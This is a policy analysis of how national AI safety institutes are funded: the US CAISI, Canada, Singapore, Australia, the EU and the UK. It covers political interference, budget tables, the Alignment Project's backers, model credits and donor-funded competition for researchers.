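In December 2023, within weeks of the institute's launch, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund AI safety research at outside organisations. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for the funding or given Congress enough information, and they questioned the scientific quality of some work in the field. News reports identified RAND, a research organisation, as an intended recipient.

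Critics worried about a donor's influence on a public institute because RAND had received substantial grants for AI research from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The proposed award, however, would have moved public money to RAND, not private money to NIST. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process. Lofgren and Obernolte, two of the letter's signatories, now want a larger budget for CAISI. They had objected to how NIST planned to spend the money, and an open competition could have addressed much of that objection.

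The White House intervened more forcefully in April 2026 when, according to Transformer, it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

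The administration has also restricted what the public can learn about CAISI's work. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, after renegotiating earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives. The Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, two months after asking Congress for money to publish such assessments.

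The administration controlled CAISI by choosing its director and deciding what it could publish, even while asking Congress to increase its funding. Domestic public funding had made the centre independent of donors, but the president could still control it.

Private money would probably not have prevented these interventions, because a testing team inside NIST would have reported to the commerce secretary even if a foundation had paid for it. The foundation could have withdrawn its grant in protest, but that would have left the team without money and the assessments still unpublished. A separate, donor-funded organisation could have protected publication better, but it would lack CAISI's access to classified information.

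Some political control is also legitimate. Voters elect a president to direct federal agencies, and a government may have good reason to withhold a test result that could help someone carry out an attack. A general halt to publication is harder to justify on those grounds, since CAISI could remove sensitive details and publish the rest.

Most of this evidence comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, and part of its account relies on unnamed sources. Two of them said CAISI was still testing models and doing research, so the interventions seem to have harmed the centre's public reporting and leadership more than its technical work. CAISI had little influence over the government's decision to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, even though it appears to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier.

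A larger appropriation would not solve these problems. Obernolte's bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its director. Congress could go further by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish its findings, with exceptions for national security. It could also replace "up to" with "no less than" in the next explanatory statement to guarantee the centre a minimum budget, but only for a year.

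## Other governments: time-limited programmes, host agencies and foreign aid

The national governments of Canada, Singapore and Australia fund their institutes and have published the amounts. Canada and Singapore funded theirs for about five years. Australia budgeted for four years and added a yearly sum with no end date. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and France placed the work inside larger organisations, which makes its cost harder to identify. It is less clear who pays in lower-income countries such as Kenya and India, because a government can join the international network or announce an institute without funding one.

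### Canada's five-year programme

The Canadian government promised C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, alongside C$2 billion for computing, according to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, coordinates the country's AI research strategy. The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute that November with an "initial budget" of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the unrelated American centre.

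The Centre for Future Generations says the money is in the federal budget for 2024 to 2029. Canada's financial year runs from April to March, so the funding most likely ends in March 2029. The institute opened more than seven months into the first year, so it had about four years and four months to spend five years of funding.

Of the total, C$27 million goes to CIFAR for research that outside investigators propose, which leaves up to C$23 million for the institute's work inside government. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, this work is split between the department, which runs an office for policy and international relations, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, which carries out projects that the government chooses. The council had begun 13 of these projects, on subjects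 such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The briefing also lists C$1 million for research on AI alignment with Britain's institute.

CIFAR's awards started slowly. Its C$27 million averages C$5.4 million a year, but the programme awarded only C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten one-year grants of C$100,000 each made up C$1 million of this (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). To award the remaining C$24.6 million by March 2029, CIFAR would have to give out about C$7.6 million a year from January 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The true figure is lower because some of the money must cover running costs. New grant schemes often start small, so the slow first year is not necessarily a sign of trouble, but CIFAR could reach 2029 with money left over.

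The government could easily end this part of the programme, because it would not have to dismiss any civil servants or close a public body. Many of the grants last only a year, and ministers could decline to renew the agreement that funds CIFAR. The department's own office might outlast the research programme, because a department can usually pay a few officials from its general budget. Canada would then still have an institute, but one with little money for research.

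The briefing does not mention funding after the first five years. However, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026) promised C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate models. The passage does not specify the period the money covers or whether it is in addition to the 2024 sum.

The new money is probably additional to the 2024 sum. The strategy promises that Canada "will invest" it, whereas it describes an older job-matching scheme as money that Canada "is investing" through the 2025 budget. The new sum is also meant to expand the institute, while a ministerial briefing, the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on Canada's AI advantage, lists the 2024 sum as money to create it. The identical amount is still a reason for caution, as is the strategy's mix of new and previously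 announced measures, which Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) points out.

If the second C$50 million is new, its value to the institute depends on the period:

| Use of the C$50 million in the 2026 strategy | Institute's average yearly budget to March 2029 | Funding after March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the 2024 promise | C$10 million | None |
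| New, spread over three years from 2026/27 | C$26.7 million | None |
| New, spread over five years from 2026/27 | C$20 million | C$10 million a year to March 2031 |
| New, spread over the strategy's ten years | C$15 million | C$5 million a year to March 2036 |

The three-year version would give the institute the most money, but its funding would also drop most sharply when the programme ended. The ten-year version would add the least each year but would keep a small institute running well beyond the present term.

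Canada has tended to extend funding for its AI programmes in instalments. According to the same ministerial briefing, the government gave the three national AI research institutes C$24 million over two years in its 2024 autumn statement to continue their commercial work. In its 2026 strategy, it promises to renew funding for an AI programme at the Standards Council of Canada. If the government treats the safety institute the same way, it will probably offer another fixed-term grant in 2029 instead of a permanent budget.

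### Singapore's grant for a wider centre

Singapore's funding predates its institute. In July 2021 two public bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the National Research Foundation, promised S$50 million over five years for research on "digital trust", according to IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021). Digital trust includes AI safety, but also privacy, identity and compliance. Research in the field includes work on software that can analyse data without revealing it.

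The money paid to set up the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). The centre dates its grant from 1 October 2022. IMDA made it Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About us* page gives the centre's funding as the same S$50 million.

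The grant averages S$10 million a year, but it funds the whole centre. The institute's share could be much smaller, depending on how much the centre spends on privacy and its other subjects. If the centre spent the grant at a steady rate, it had about S$34 million left when it became the institute.

The five years of funding probably run until the end of September 2027, because both the centre and the institute give October 2022 as the start of the grant. If the five years began with the 2021 announcement, the funding ended in July 2026.

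A renewal would probably come through Singapore's next five-year plan for public research. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* reports that the S$50 million came under one of these plans, Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025. If the government did not renew the grant, the university would have to pay the staff itself, find another funder or let them go. Companies might pay for some of the centre's privacy research, since they can use it in their products, but they have less reason to pay for a public body to test other companies' models.

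Singapore avoided waiting for a new budget by using an existing centre. The Centre for Future Generations observed in 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, trying to provoke harmful behaviour from it, while the European Union had yet to produce comparable work. The disadvantage is that the government set the size and length of the grant almost three years before it gave the centre the role of a safety institute.

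### Australia's ongoing budget

The Australian Government's *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26*, a budget update, gives the country's AI safety institute about A$30 million over four years, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30 with no end date. People usually mention only the four-year sum, which makes the funding look like another fixed-term programme. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which includes the institute, gives the same figures in *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*, a document for the Senate.

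The update allocates A$3.6 million for 2025–26, A$10.5 million for 2026–27, A$7.8 million for 2027–28 and A$8.0 million for 2028–29. The government gives the total as A$29.8 million, although the rounded yearly figures add up to A$29.9 million. Australian budgets normally plan four years ahead, so the end of this period does not mark the end of the programme.

Australia's institute has an ongoing budget, so it will continue unless the government decides to stop it, while Canada's government must make a new decision to keep its institute going after 2029. The Australian institute therefore avoids the repeated requests for money that some other Australian bodies face. In the same budget update, the government gave the national science agency, CSIRO, an extra A$233.0 million for two years and put off any decision about later funding. It also gave the climate department A$6.4 million to continue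 regulatory functions for a single year.

Australia's institute could still be cut. Parliament votes on departmental spending every year, and ministers can reduce an ongoing budget at any time. The update took A$147.6 million over five years from other programmes run by the institute's parent department and related bodies, with more than nine-tenths coming from money not yet committed. A new institute that hires slowly is exposed to this kind of saving, and Australia's has to spend almost three times as much in its second year as in its first.

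The budget is also small. It falls by 26 per cent after 2026–27, which suggests that that year's budget includes some set-up costs, and then stays close to A$8 million. The A$7.9 million for 2029–30 is only about 1 per cent more than the sum for 2027–28, so if prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, it will buy nearly 4 per cent less.

In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian MP Kate Chaney argues that Australia's institute receives too little and that Britain's receives 16 times as much. Her ratio matches Britain's original funding of £240 million over four years, converted at about two Australian dollars to the pound. The increase Britain announced in October 2026 raises the ratio to about 24.

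Chaney argues that Britain's institute gets early access to new models because it is well funded. She gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which British testers examined and Australian testers did not. Her argument has some support. Some AI companies told researchers at the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work. Good work requires specialists, whom an institute with a small budget cannot afford. But the British institute's access was still reportedly interrupted in September 2026, despite its funding. A larger budget would make Australia's institute more useful to developers but would not give it any right to access their models.

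### Units within host agencies

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission took the office's first €46.5 million from existing budgets. The Commission could therefore open the office without asking for more money, but other EU programmes lost the same amount.

EU money belongs in the category of domestic public funding, even though the EU is not a state, because EU law obliges member governments to contribute to the common budget. A member cannot withdraw its share of the AI Office's funding the way a foundation can stop a grant.

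In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations expected funding for the EU's AI Office to be stable because the AI Act gives the office legal duties, though it did not know how large later budgets would be. The EU plans its spending in seven-year periods, and the current one ends in December 2027. The next spending plan will affect how much the office can spend on staff and testing.

Money does not seem to have been the office's main difficulty at first. More than three months after its launch, it had not appointed a chief scientist or a head for its AI safety unit, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The American institute found a head of AI safety within 74 days, on a budget of $10 million.

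Japan, South Korea and France opened or planned their institutes before publishing clear budgets for them. In France, two public bodies, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE, announced a joint evaluation programme in May 2024. The Centre for Future Generations listed the funding in Japan and France as "unclear" and left South Korea out of its comparison for lack of detail. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, also noted in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) that neither France nor Japan had announced a budget. These accounts are more than two years old, so the institutes may now have budgets of their own.

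An institute's funding figure may be missing simply because the host pays its staff from a general budget, without setting a separate sum for the institute. When two bodies share the work, as in France, each may pay its own employees, so neither body's accounts show the total.

Established institutes usually had 20 to 30 staff in 2024. If each employee cost US$200,000 a year, including premises and support, a team of that size would cost roughly US$4 million to US$6 million a year, excluding computing. The US$200,000 figure is an assumption, and pay differs between countries, but an agency with a large budget could plausibly absorb a few million dollars without a separate grant.

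This arrangement has no renewal date, which is an advantage over Canada's and Singapore's. Employees on the host's permanent payroll can stay as long as the host needs them. But outsiders cannot easily see a cut. The agency's managers could move half the testers to other work without changing any published figure. A government could make such cuts visible by requiring the host to report the institute's spending and staff numbers each year. It could also set a minimum budget, as Congress did for NIST's AI work but not for CAISI.

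Countries that use this model fund the work with national public money from the start. They need to take over from outside funders only if a foundation, company or foreign government also pays for part of it.

### Lower-income countries

Kenya is the only African member of the international network. It joined in September 2024, before it had an institute, when the American secretaries of state and commerce confirmed that it would take the last place. According to CSIS, Italy and Germany had seemed more likely candidates because they had signed the network's founding statement. CSIS thought the inclusion of Kenya, France and Australia meant that more institutes were on the way.

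A country can join the network of institutes before it funds an institute of its own. Australia was a founding member in 2024, but funding for its institute started only in the financial year 2025–26. Kenya's membership is therefore not evidence that it has a budget for one.

India is not one of the network's ten members, but Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* includes it in a second wave of countries where institutes are emerging. The paper also mentions Brazil, which announced an institute for environmental uses of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. That institute may not fit the usual definition of a safety institute, since a body that applies AI to environmental problems need not test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

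Kore and Dhawan separate institutes that are already operating from those that governments have only announced, and both from network members that have no formal institute. The distinction matters because an operating institute needs a source of money to pay its staff, while a government may announce an institute years before funding it. To show that an institute has domestic public funding, a government would need to identify a line in the national budget, or staff and costs in the accounts of a public host. For Kenya and India, the size and source of any such funding remain unconfirmed.

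A foreign government would help an institute most with a grant for salaries, which would pay its core costs. Training, computing time or travel to network meetings would be useful but would not keep a testing team employed. Research grants to universities would help the institute only indirectly. For example, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government jointly support AI for Development, a programme that pays for AI research in lower-income countries. A grant from the programme to a university in Nairobi might train people whom a Kenyan institute could later hire, but the programme's money would count as support for the institute only if the institute itself received it.

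Kore and Dhawan describe a network programme to help set up small institutes or regional centres in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. There is reason to doubt that the programme was running when they wrote, because they attribute it to the CSIS report, which appeared before the network's first meeting and recommended what the members should do next. It is safer to treat the programme as a proposal until a member government funds it.

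The same article suggests that institutes in countries with limited resources may need industry contributions, research grants and international support. It also reports a concern that without enough money they will be token members of the network. Outside support could help them avoid that, but their governments would have to replace it when it ended.

Lower local salaries would make a Kenyan testing team, for example, cheaper than Australia's institute, which costs about US$5 million a year. The saving might be smaller than it first appears, because commercial computing services usually charge similar prices everywhere and experienced evaluators can move abroad or work remotely for foreign companies. An aid programme that paid well above the civil service scale would help with recruitment, but it would also increase what the government eventually has to pay.

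Aid also depends on politics in the donor country. A government under pressure to save money may cut an aid grant before it cuts its own institute, because the people who lose the aid cannot vote in its elections. The recipient would then face two budget decisions, one abroad and one at home, and would control only the one at home.

### Comparing the budgets

The table converts the published sums into yearly averages in US dollars, using rates of US$0.70 for the Canadian dollar, US$0.74 for the Singapore dollar, US$0.65 for the Australian dollar, US$1.10 for the euro and US$1.30 for the pound. "Unconfirmed" means that no reliable figure is available for comparison, not that the government spends nothing.

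| Country | Host | Sum | Period | Yearly average | Source of money | End date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | Five years, probably from 2024/25 | C$10 million (US$7.0 million) | National government | Probably March 2029 | Announced; C$27 million of it allotted to CIFAR, which awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 |
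| Canada (2026) | As above | C$50 million, possibly additional | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | National government | Unconfirmed | Announced |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the whole centre | Five years, probably from October 2022 | S$10 million (US$7.4 million) | IMDA and National Research Foundation | Probably September 2027 | Allotted |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.8 million, then A$7.9 million a year | Four years from 2025–26, then ongoing | A$7.5 million (US$4.8 million) for the first four years | National government | None | Announced in budget papers |
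| European Union | European Commission | €46.5 million for the whole AI Office | Unconfirmed | €9.3 million (US$10.2 million) if it covers five years | EU budget | Unconfirmed | Allotted as set-up money |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Operating |
| South Korea | Government-funded research organisation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Budget unconfirmed |
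| France | Inria and LNE (2024) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Budget unconfirmed |
| Kenya | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Network member |
| India | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Budget unconfirmed |
| United Kingdom | Science department; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million (US$78 million) | National government | March 2030 | Allotted; a further £120 million announced |
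| United States | NIST | Up to US$10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | US$10 million | Congress | September 2026, then a stopgap to 11 December | Allotted |

Britain's yearly budget is 8 to 16 times the size of the others, even without the October 2026 increase. The other confirmed budgets are roughly US$5 million to US$10 million a year.

Countries also rank differently by yearly average than by total. The United States had committed less in total to its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore, as the Center for AI Policy argued in 2024, but the American sum covered a much shorter period. The group acknowledged that the United States would rank near the middle on a yearly basis. America's US$10 million is larger than the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian yearly averages.

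The EU's rank is a guess, because the Center for AI Policy could not find what period the €46.5 million covers. It assumed five years, which puts the EU's annual funding level with that of the United States. If the money covered only two years, the AI Office would have had €23 million a year, or about two and a half times the American budget.

The Center for AI Policy also compared safety budgets with private investment in AI, and the United States again did badly because its AI industry is so large. This comparison is more relevant to who should pay than to how much an institute needs, because testing a model costs about as much in Ottawa as in Washington, wherever its developer is based.

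Differences in purpose also make the budgets harder to compare. Canada's average annual funding is higher than Australia's, but more than half of it goes to CIFAR for outside research. That leaves at most C$4.6 million a year (about US$3.2 million) for work inside government. Australia set up its institute to monitor AI risks from within government and to support agencies and regulators. If the institute spends most of its money on its own staff, it will have a larger internal team than Canada's on a smaller total budget.

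Like the British and American budgets, these figures exclude anything other public bodies provide free of charge. Such support may be worth more to a small institute than to a large one. A team with US$5 million a year would struggle to buy much computing, so access to a national supercomputer could let it test more than a modest budget increase would.

Several of these budgets come up for decision at about the same time. Singapore's grant probably ends in September 2027, the EU's spending period in December 2027, Canada's first programme in March 2029 and Britain's settlement in March 2030. If two or three governments cut back together, the others could not easily take over the lost work, because of those with confirmed budgets, only Britain has much to spare.

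## Support from philanthropies and AI developers

Britain's institute and CAISI both receive help that does not appear in their budgets. In Britain, most of the confirmed outside cash goes to the Alignment Project, which gives grants to researchers at other organisations. AI companies also provide access to their models and usage credits, which are harder to value than cash. CAISI's published budget papers list no donations, so the evidence on donations comes mainly from Britain.

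### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, according to its *Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The fund supports research on preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions and on designing systems that would not attempt them. In February 2026, six new partners joined and the total rose by £12 million to £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

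OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This was 21 per cent of the enlarged fund and 47 per cent of the increase. The institute lists 16 backers, including itself.

| Type of backer | Organisations | Classification | Confirmed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public bodies | AI Security Institute, UKRI, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | Domestic public funding | Unconfirmed |
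| Foreign public bodies and CIFAR | Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, CIFAR | Outside support | Canada: probably C$1 million |
| AI and cloud computing companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Outside support | OpenAI: £5.6 million; AWS: computing of unconfirmed value |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | Outside support | Unconfirmed |

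The Canadian figure, about £0.5 million, comes from the ministerial briefing that lists C$1 million for alignment research with Britain's institute. The source of the remaining £21 million or so, more than three-quarters of the fund, is unconfirmed. British taxpayers may have provided most of it or only a small part.

The £27 million total may also include investments, or computing valued at list price, in which case the fund has less cash for grants than the total suggests. Some of the backers are investors, who expect a return and can buy shares in companies that apply, and AWS provides computing.

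### How the fund selects and pays researchers

The backers do not appear to pay into a single account. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), each grant agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the researcher's employer, and backers set different conditions. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant. The institute runs the competition and coordinates the backers, but it may never hold much of their money.

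This arrangement lets private backers pay for work that the institute finds hard to fund. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, while projects across the fund could last up to two years. The shorter period probably reflects the government's financial year, because the institute planned to choose projects in November 2025 and the year ended in March 2026.

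British subsidy rules are another obstacle. A business could be ineligible for a grant if it had received more than £315,000 of a certain kind of public aid over three financial years. A private investor could still offer it money in exchange for a stake.

The institute received more than 800 short proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its researchers, acting as "research sponsors", reviewed them. The institute shortlisted 101, and the sponsors helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. A separate panel assessed the full applications without the sponsors, who might have favoured projects they had helped to write, and a selection board made the final decisions. Sixty projects in eight countries won funding, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. That was less than 8 per cent of the proposals.

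Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. It covers salaries, equipment, travel and overheads, but not lobbying. Recipients can use AWS computing. They can also get regular advice from the institute's staff, so public employees help to supervise research that companies and philanthropies partly pay for.

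In February 2026 the institute promised to open a second round that summer. By August it told researchers that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants (UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*). The fund had grown by 80 per cent in seven months but had not become a regular programme, and backers who pledge money for one round have no obligation to pay for the next.

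### How funders can influence research

OpenAI wrote that its grant increased the number of projects the fund could afford but did not influence how it selected them. The timing supports this claim for the first round. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its grant, so the company is unlikely to have affected the research priorities or who applied.

However, the UK AI Security Institute gave backers more power than OpenAI says it used. The institute says each backer could "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic and AWS backed the fund from the start, so they had more opportunity than OpenAI to apply their own criteria, whether or not they did.

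Backers may also have some control over results. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the project and on who funded it. Researchers own the intellectual property they create, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others, which might let company backers use the results without paying.

A funder can influence which research gets done without choosing individual grants, because money for one subject attracts researchers to it and leaves them less time for others. For example, a company might prefer to fund alignment research, which could improve its products, over research on whether the company obeys the law or whether governments should restrict its models.

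OpenAI's reasons for making the grant lend some support to this concern. The company argues that developers are uniquely placed to do research that requires advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. If everyone accepted this division of labour, outsiders would do less work on the newest models, where they might find faults in the developers' products.

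Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, argues in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that AI companies' safety work covers a fairly narrow range of approaches and that independent organisations can try others. This is a reason to welcome the fund anyway. The Alignment Project's first grants support his argument, since they include work in economics, mathematics and cognitive science.

A further complication is that some of the fund's advisers have ties to grant recipients or AI companies. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Bengio is also among the experts who "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The panel and the selection board choose the grants, and the institute considers conflicts of interest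 when it reviews applications. But the field is small, so it would be hard to find advisers with no connection to applicants or AI companies.

The institute had set its research priorities before OpenAI joined, so the first round provides little evidence that the company steered the field. A second round would have been a better test, because applicants would have known in advance which companies were paying. The institute could make such influence easier to detect by publishing each backer's contribution, any scoring criteria it used and any limits it placed on publication.

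### Access to models

Outsiders can struggle to check how much free access developers have promised under their voluntary agreements. For example, the Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's May 2026 agreements from its website.

Developers also benefit from the arrangement, which gives them a reason to cooperate even without a legal duty. Irving describes the institute's attempts to break the safeguards that companies build to stop people from using their models for biological attacks. Companies get free expert testing, can fix the faults it finds, and can tell their customers that a government examined the model.

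Access also helps the institute recruit. The institute offers potential employees "priority access to top models", along with computing resources and well-known colleagues. If a developer withdrew its models, the institute would be unable to run some tests and would become a less attractive place to work.

The access is difficult to value because much of it has no market price. The institute could pay to use a released model like any other customer, but developers do not normally sell access to early versions or let customers examine a model's internal workings.

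Free access can still cost the public money if an institute must pay for better security to get it. Resolution, a research nonprofit founded partly by former institute staff, warns that developers may refuse to share their most advanced models with independent organisations that have not invested heavily in security. It adds that developers may not be the only ones deciding who gets access. The White House's reported request in September 2026 is an example.

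### Model credits and donated staff

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits, which pay for use of the companies' models, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). HM Treasury announced £165 million of public money for the initiative. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reports that £100 million of this is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for countermeasures against pathogens.

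If their credits are counted at list price, the two companies would provide 55 per cent of a £365 million programme, more than the state. But credits can cost the company that gives them much less than their list price.

Suppose a company charges £100 for using its model. Running the model costs it £30 in electricity and equipment, and the other £70 goes towards research, staff, training new models and profit. The company has already paid to train the model, so a £100 credit costs it £30 if the laboratory would not otherwise have bought anything. On the same assumption, £200 million of credits would cost the company £60 million if the laboratory used them all, or £45 million if it used three-quarters of them.

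The company's cost can also be close to the list price. If the laboratory would otherwise have paid £100, the company gives up that income. It also loses £100 if its computers are fully booked and it has to turn away a paying customer. The two figures can differ whatever the motives of OpenAI or Anthropic, because the cost depends on what each company would otherwise have sold.

If the laboratory had planned to spend £50 million on these models, the credits would save the government at most £50 million. Extra use might still lead to useful discoveries, but it would not free any more money for salaries or equipment. The £200 million figure is also a maximum, and techUK describes it as covering "credits and access", so part of it may be for something other than ordinary model use.

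When the credits run out, scientists who have built their methods around a particular model may have to pay for it or spend time moving to another one. The laboratory will also work with Google DeepMind, and having two suppliers reduces this risk. But the government should still budget for the models its scientists will need once the credits end, as it would for the running costs of a donated machine.

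The credits also give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the AI Security Institute tests. The biosecurity initiative is separate from the institute, which limits the problem. Ministers could limit it further by keeping decisions about credits away from anyone who decides how to test or report on the companies' models.

Donors can also provide staff, by funding fellowships in government or by lending employees while continuing to pay their salaries. For example, a foundation might pay a biologist £90,000 a year to join a testing team for two years. The institute would gain a specialist it might otherwise struggle to afford, but keeping the biologist afterwards would cost it £90,000 a year.

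A donor that funds a fellowship may gain influence over who sees confidential test results, especially if it chooses the fellow. An employee on loan from an AI company would have a clearer conflict of interest, because they might expect to return to a company the institute tests. The British institute's description of its staff mentions no donor-funded posts, so this kind of support is probably small in Britain.

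### Competition for researchers

Philanthropic money can also draw people away from a public institute. In 2026 Irving and two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus to found Resolution, originally named Sequent. Resolution expected more of the institute's alignment researchers to join, and will have a large office in Berkeley, California.

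Irving is now Resolution's chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. Alex Holness-Tofts, who previously led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, is a co-founder of Resolution, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. His departure may have made it harder for the institute to run a second round.

Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution a $160 million grant, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution is guaranteed $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate CNA used in October 2026, the full grant is worth about £120 million, the same as the increase the government announced for the whole AI Security Institute that month.

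Resolution's announcement does not give the grant's length, so the table compares yearly averages for three possible periods with the institute's £60 million budget for 2026/27, before the October increase.

| Period of the grant | Guaranteed $108 million, per year | Full $160 million, per year | Full grant as a share of the institute's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £40 million | £60 million | 100% |
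| Three years | £27 million | £40 million | 66% |
| Four years | £20 million | £30 million | 50% |

Even over four years, the grant is a large budget for Resolution, which works on one subject, whereas the institute also has to pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological risks. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which supports 60 teams, but Resolution plans to pass only a small part of its money on to other researchers.

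Resolution can offer higher pay than most universities and nonprofits, but not the company shares that AI developers offer. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, mainly experienced researchers. Its founders acknowledge that such people are scarce and that hiring them may add to the shortage.

The speed of the grant is another advantage. Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation, whereas Congress had still not settled CAISI's 2027 budget eight months after the administration's request. A researcher with offers from both would have known Resolution's budget months before CAISI's.

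Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, so his departure is not clear evidence that philanthropic pay attracted him. He called the institute his favourite job so far, planned to continue advising it, and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for his post. He had joined from Google DeepMind, so the institute has gained as well as lost staff in the competition for researchers.

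The public may also benefit from Resolution's work, because Resolution intends to publish its results openly by default after checking whether they could be misused. But a nonprofit cannot take over tests that require classified information. If donors expand alignment research by hiring the government's specialists, safety research may increase overall while the government becomes less able to check models itself.

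The pressure could increase. Before it received the grant, Resolution planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if its early work succeeded. Ten times the lower figure is $1 billion (about £750 million), roughly twice what Britain's institute is due to receive in the four years to March 2030.

### Whether donors and developers are independent

When an institute receives money from both a philanthropy and an AI company, the two sources are less independent if the philanthropy's donors own shares in AI companies. A fall in share prices could then reduce both at once.

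Coefficient Giving works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it also directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Those investments do not show how much of either donor's giving now depends on AI shares.

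The connection will probably become stronger. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Resolution also hopes that the OpenAI Foundation and people who become rich when Anthropic goes public will fund safety research.

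Expectations of this wealth can affect grants before donors receive it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its budget for charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to expected future giving by Good Ventures and others. This money was for causes other than AI safety, but an organisation that raises its grants because it expects more money may also cut them if its expectations fall.

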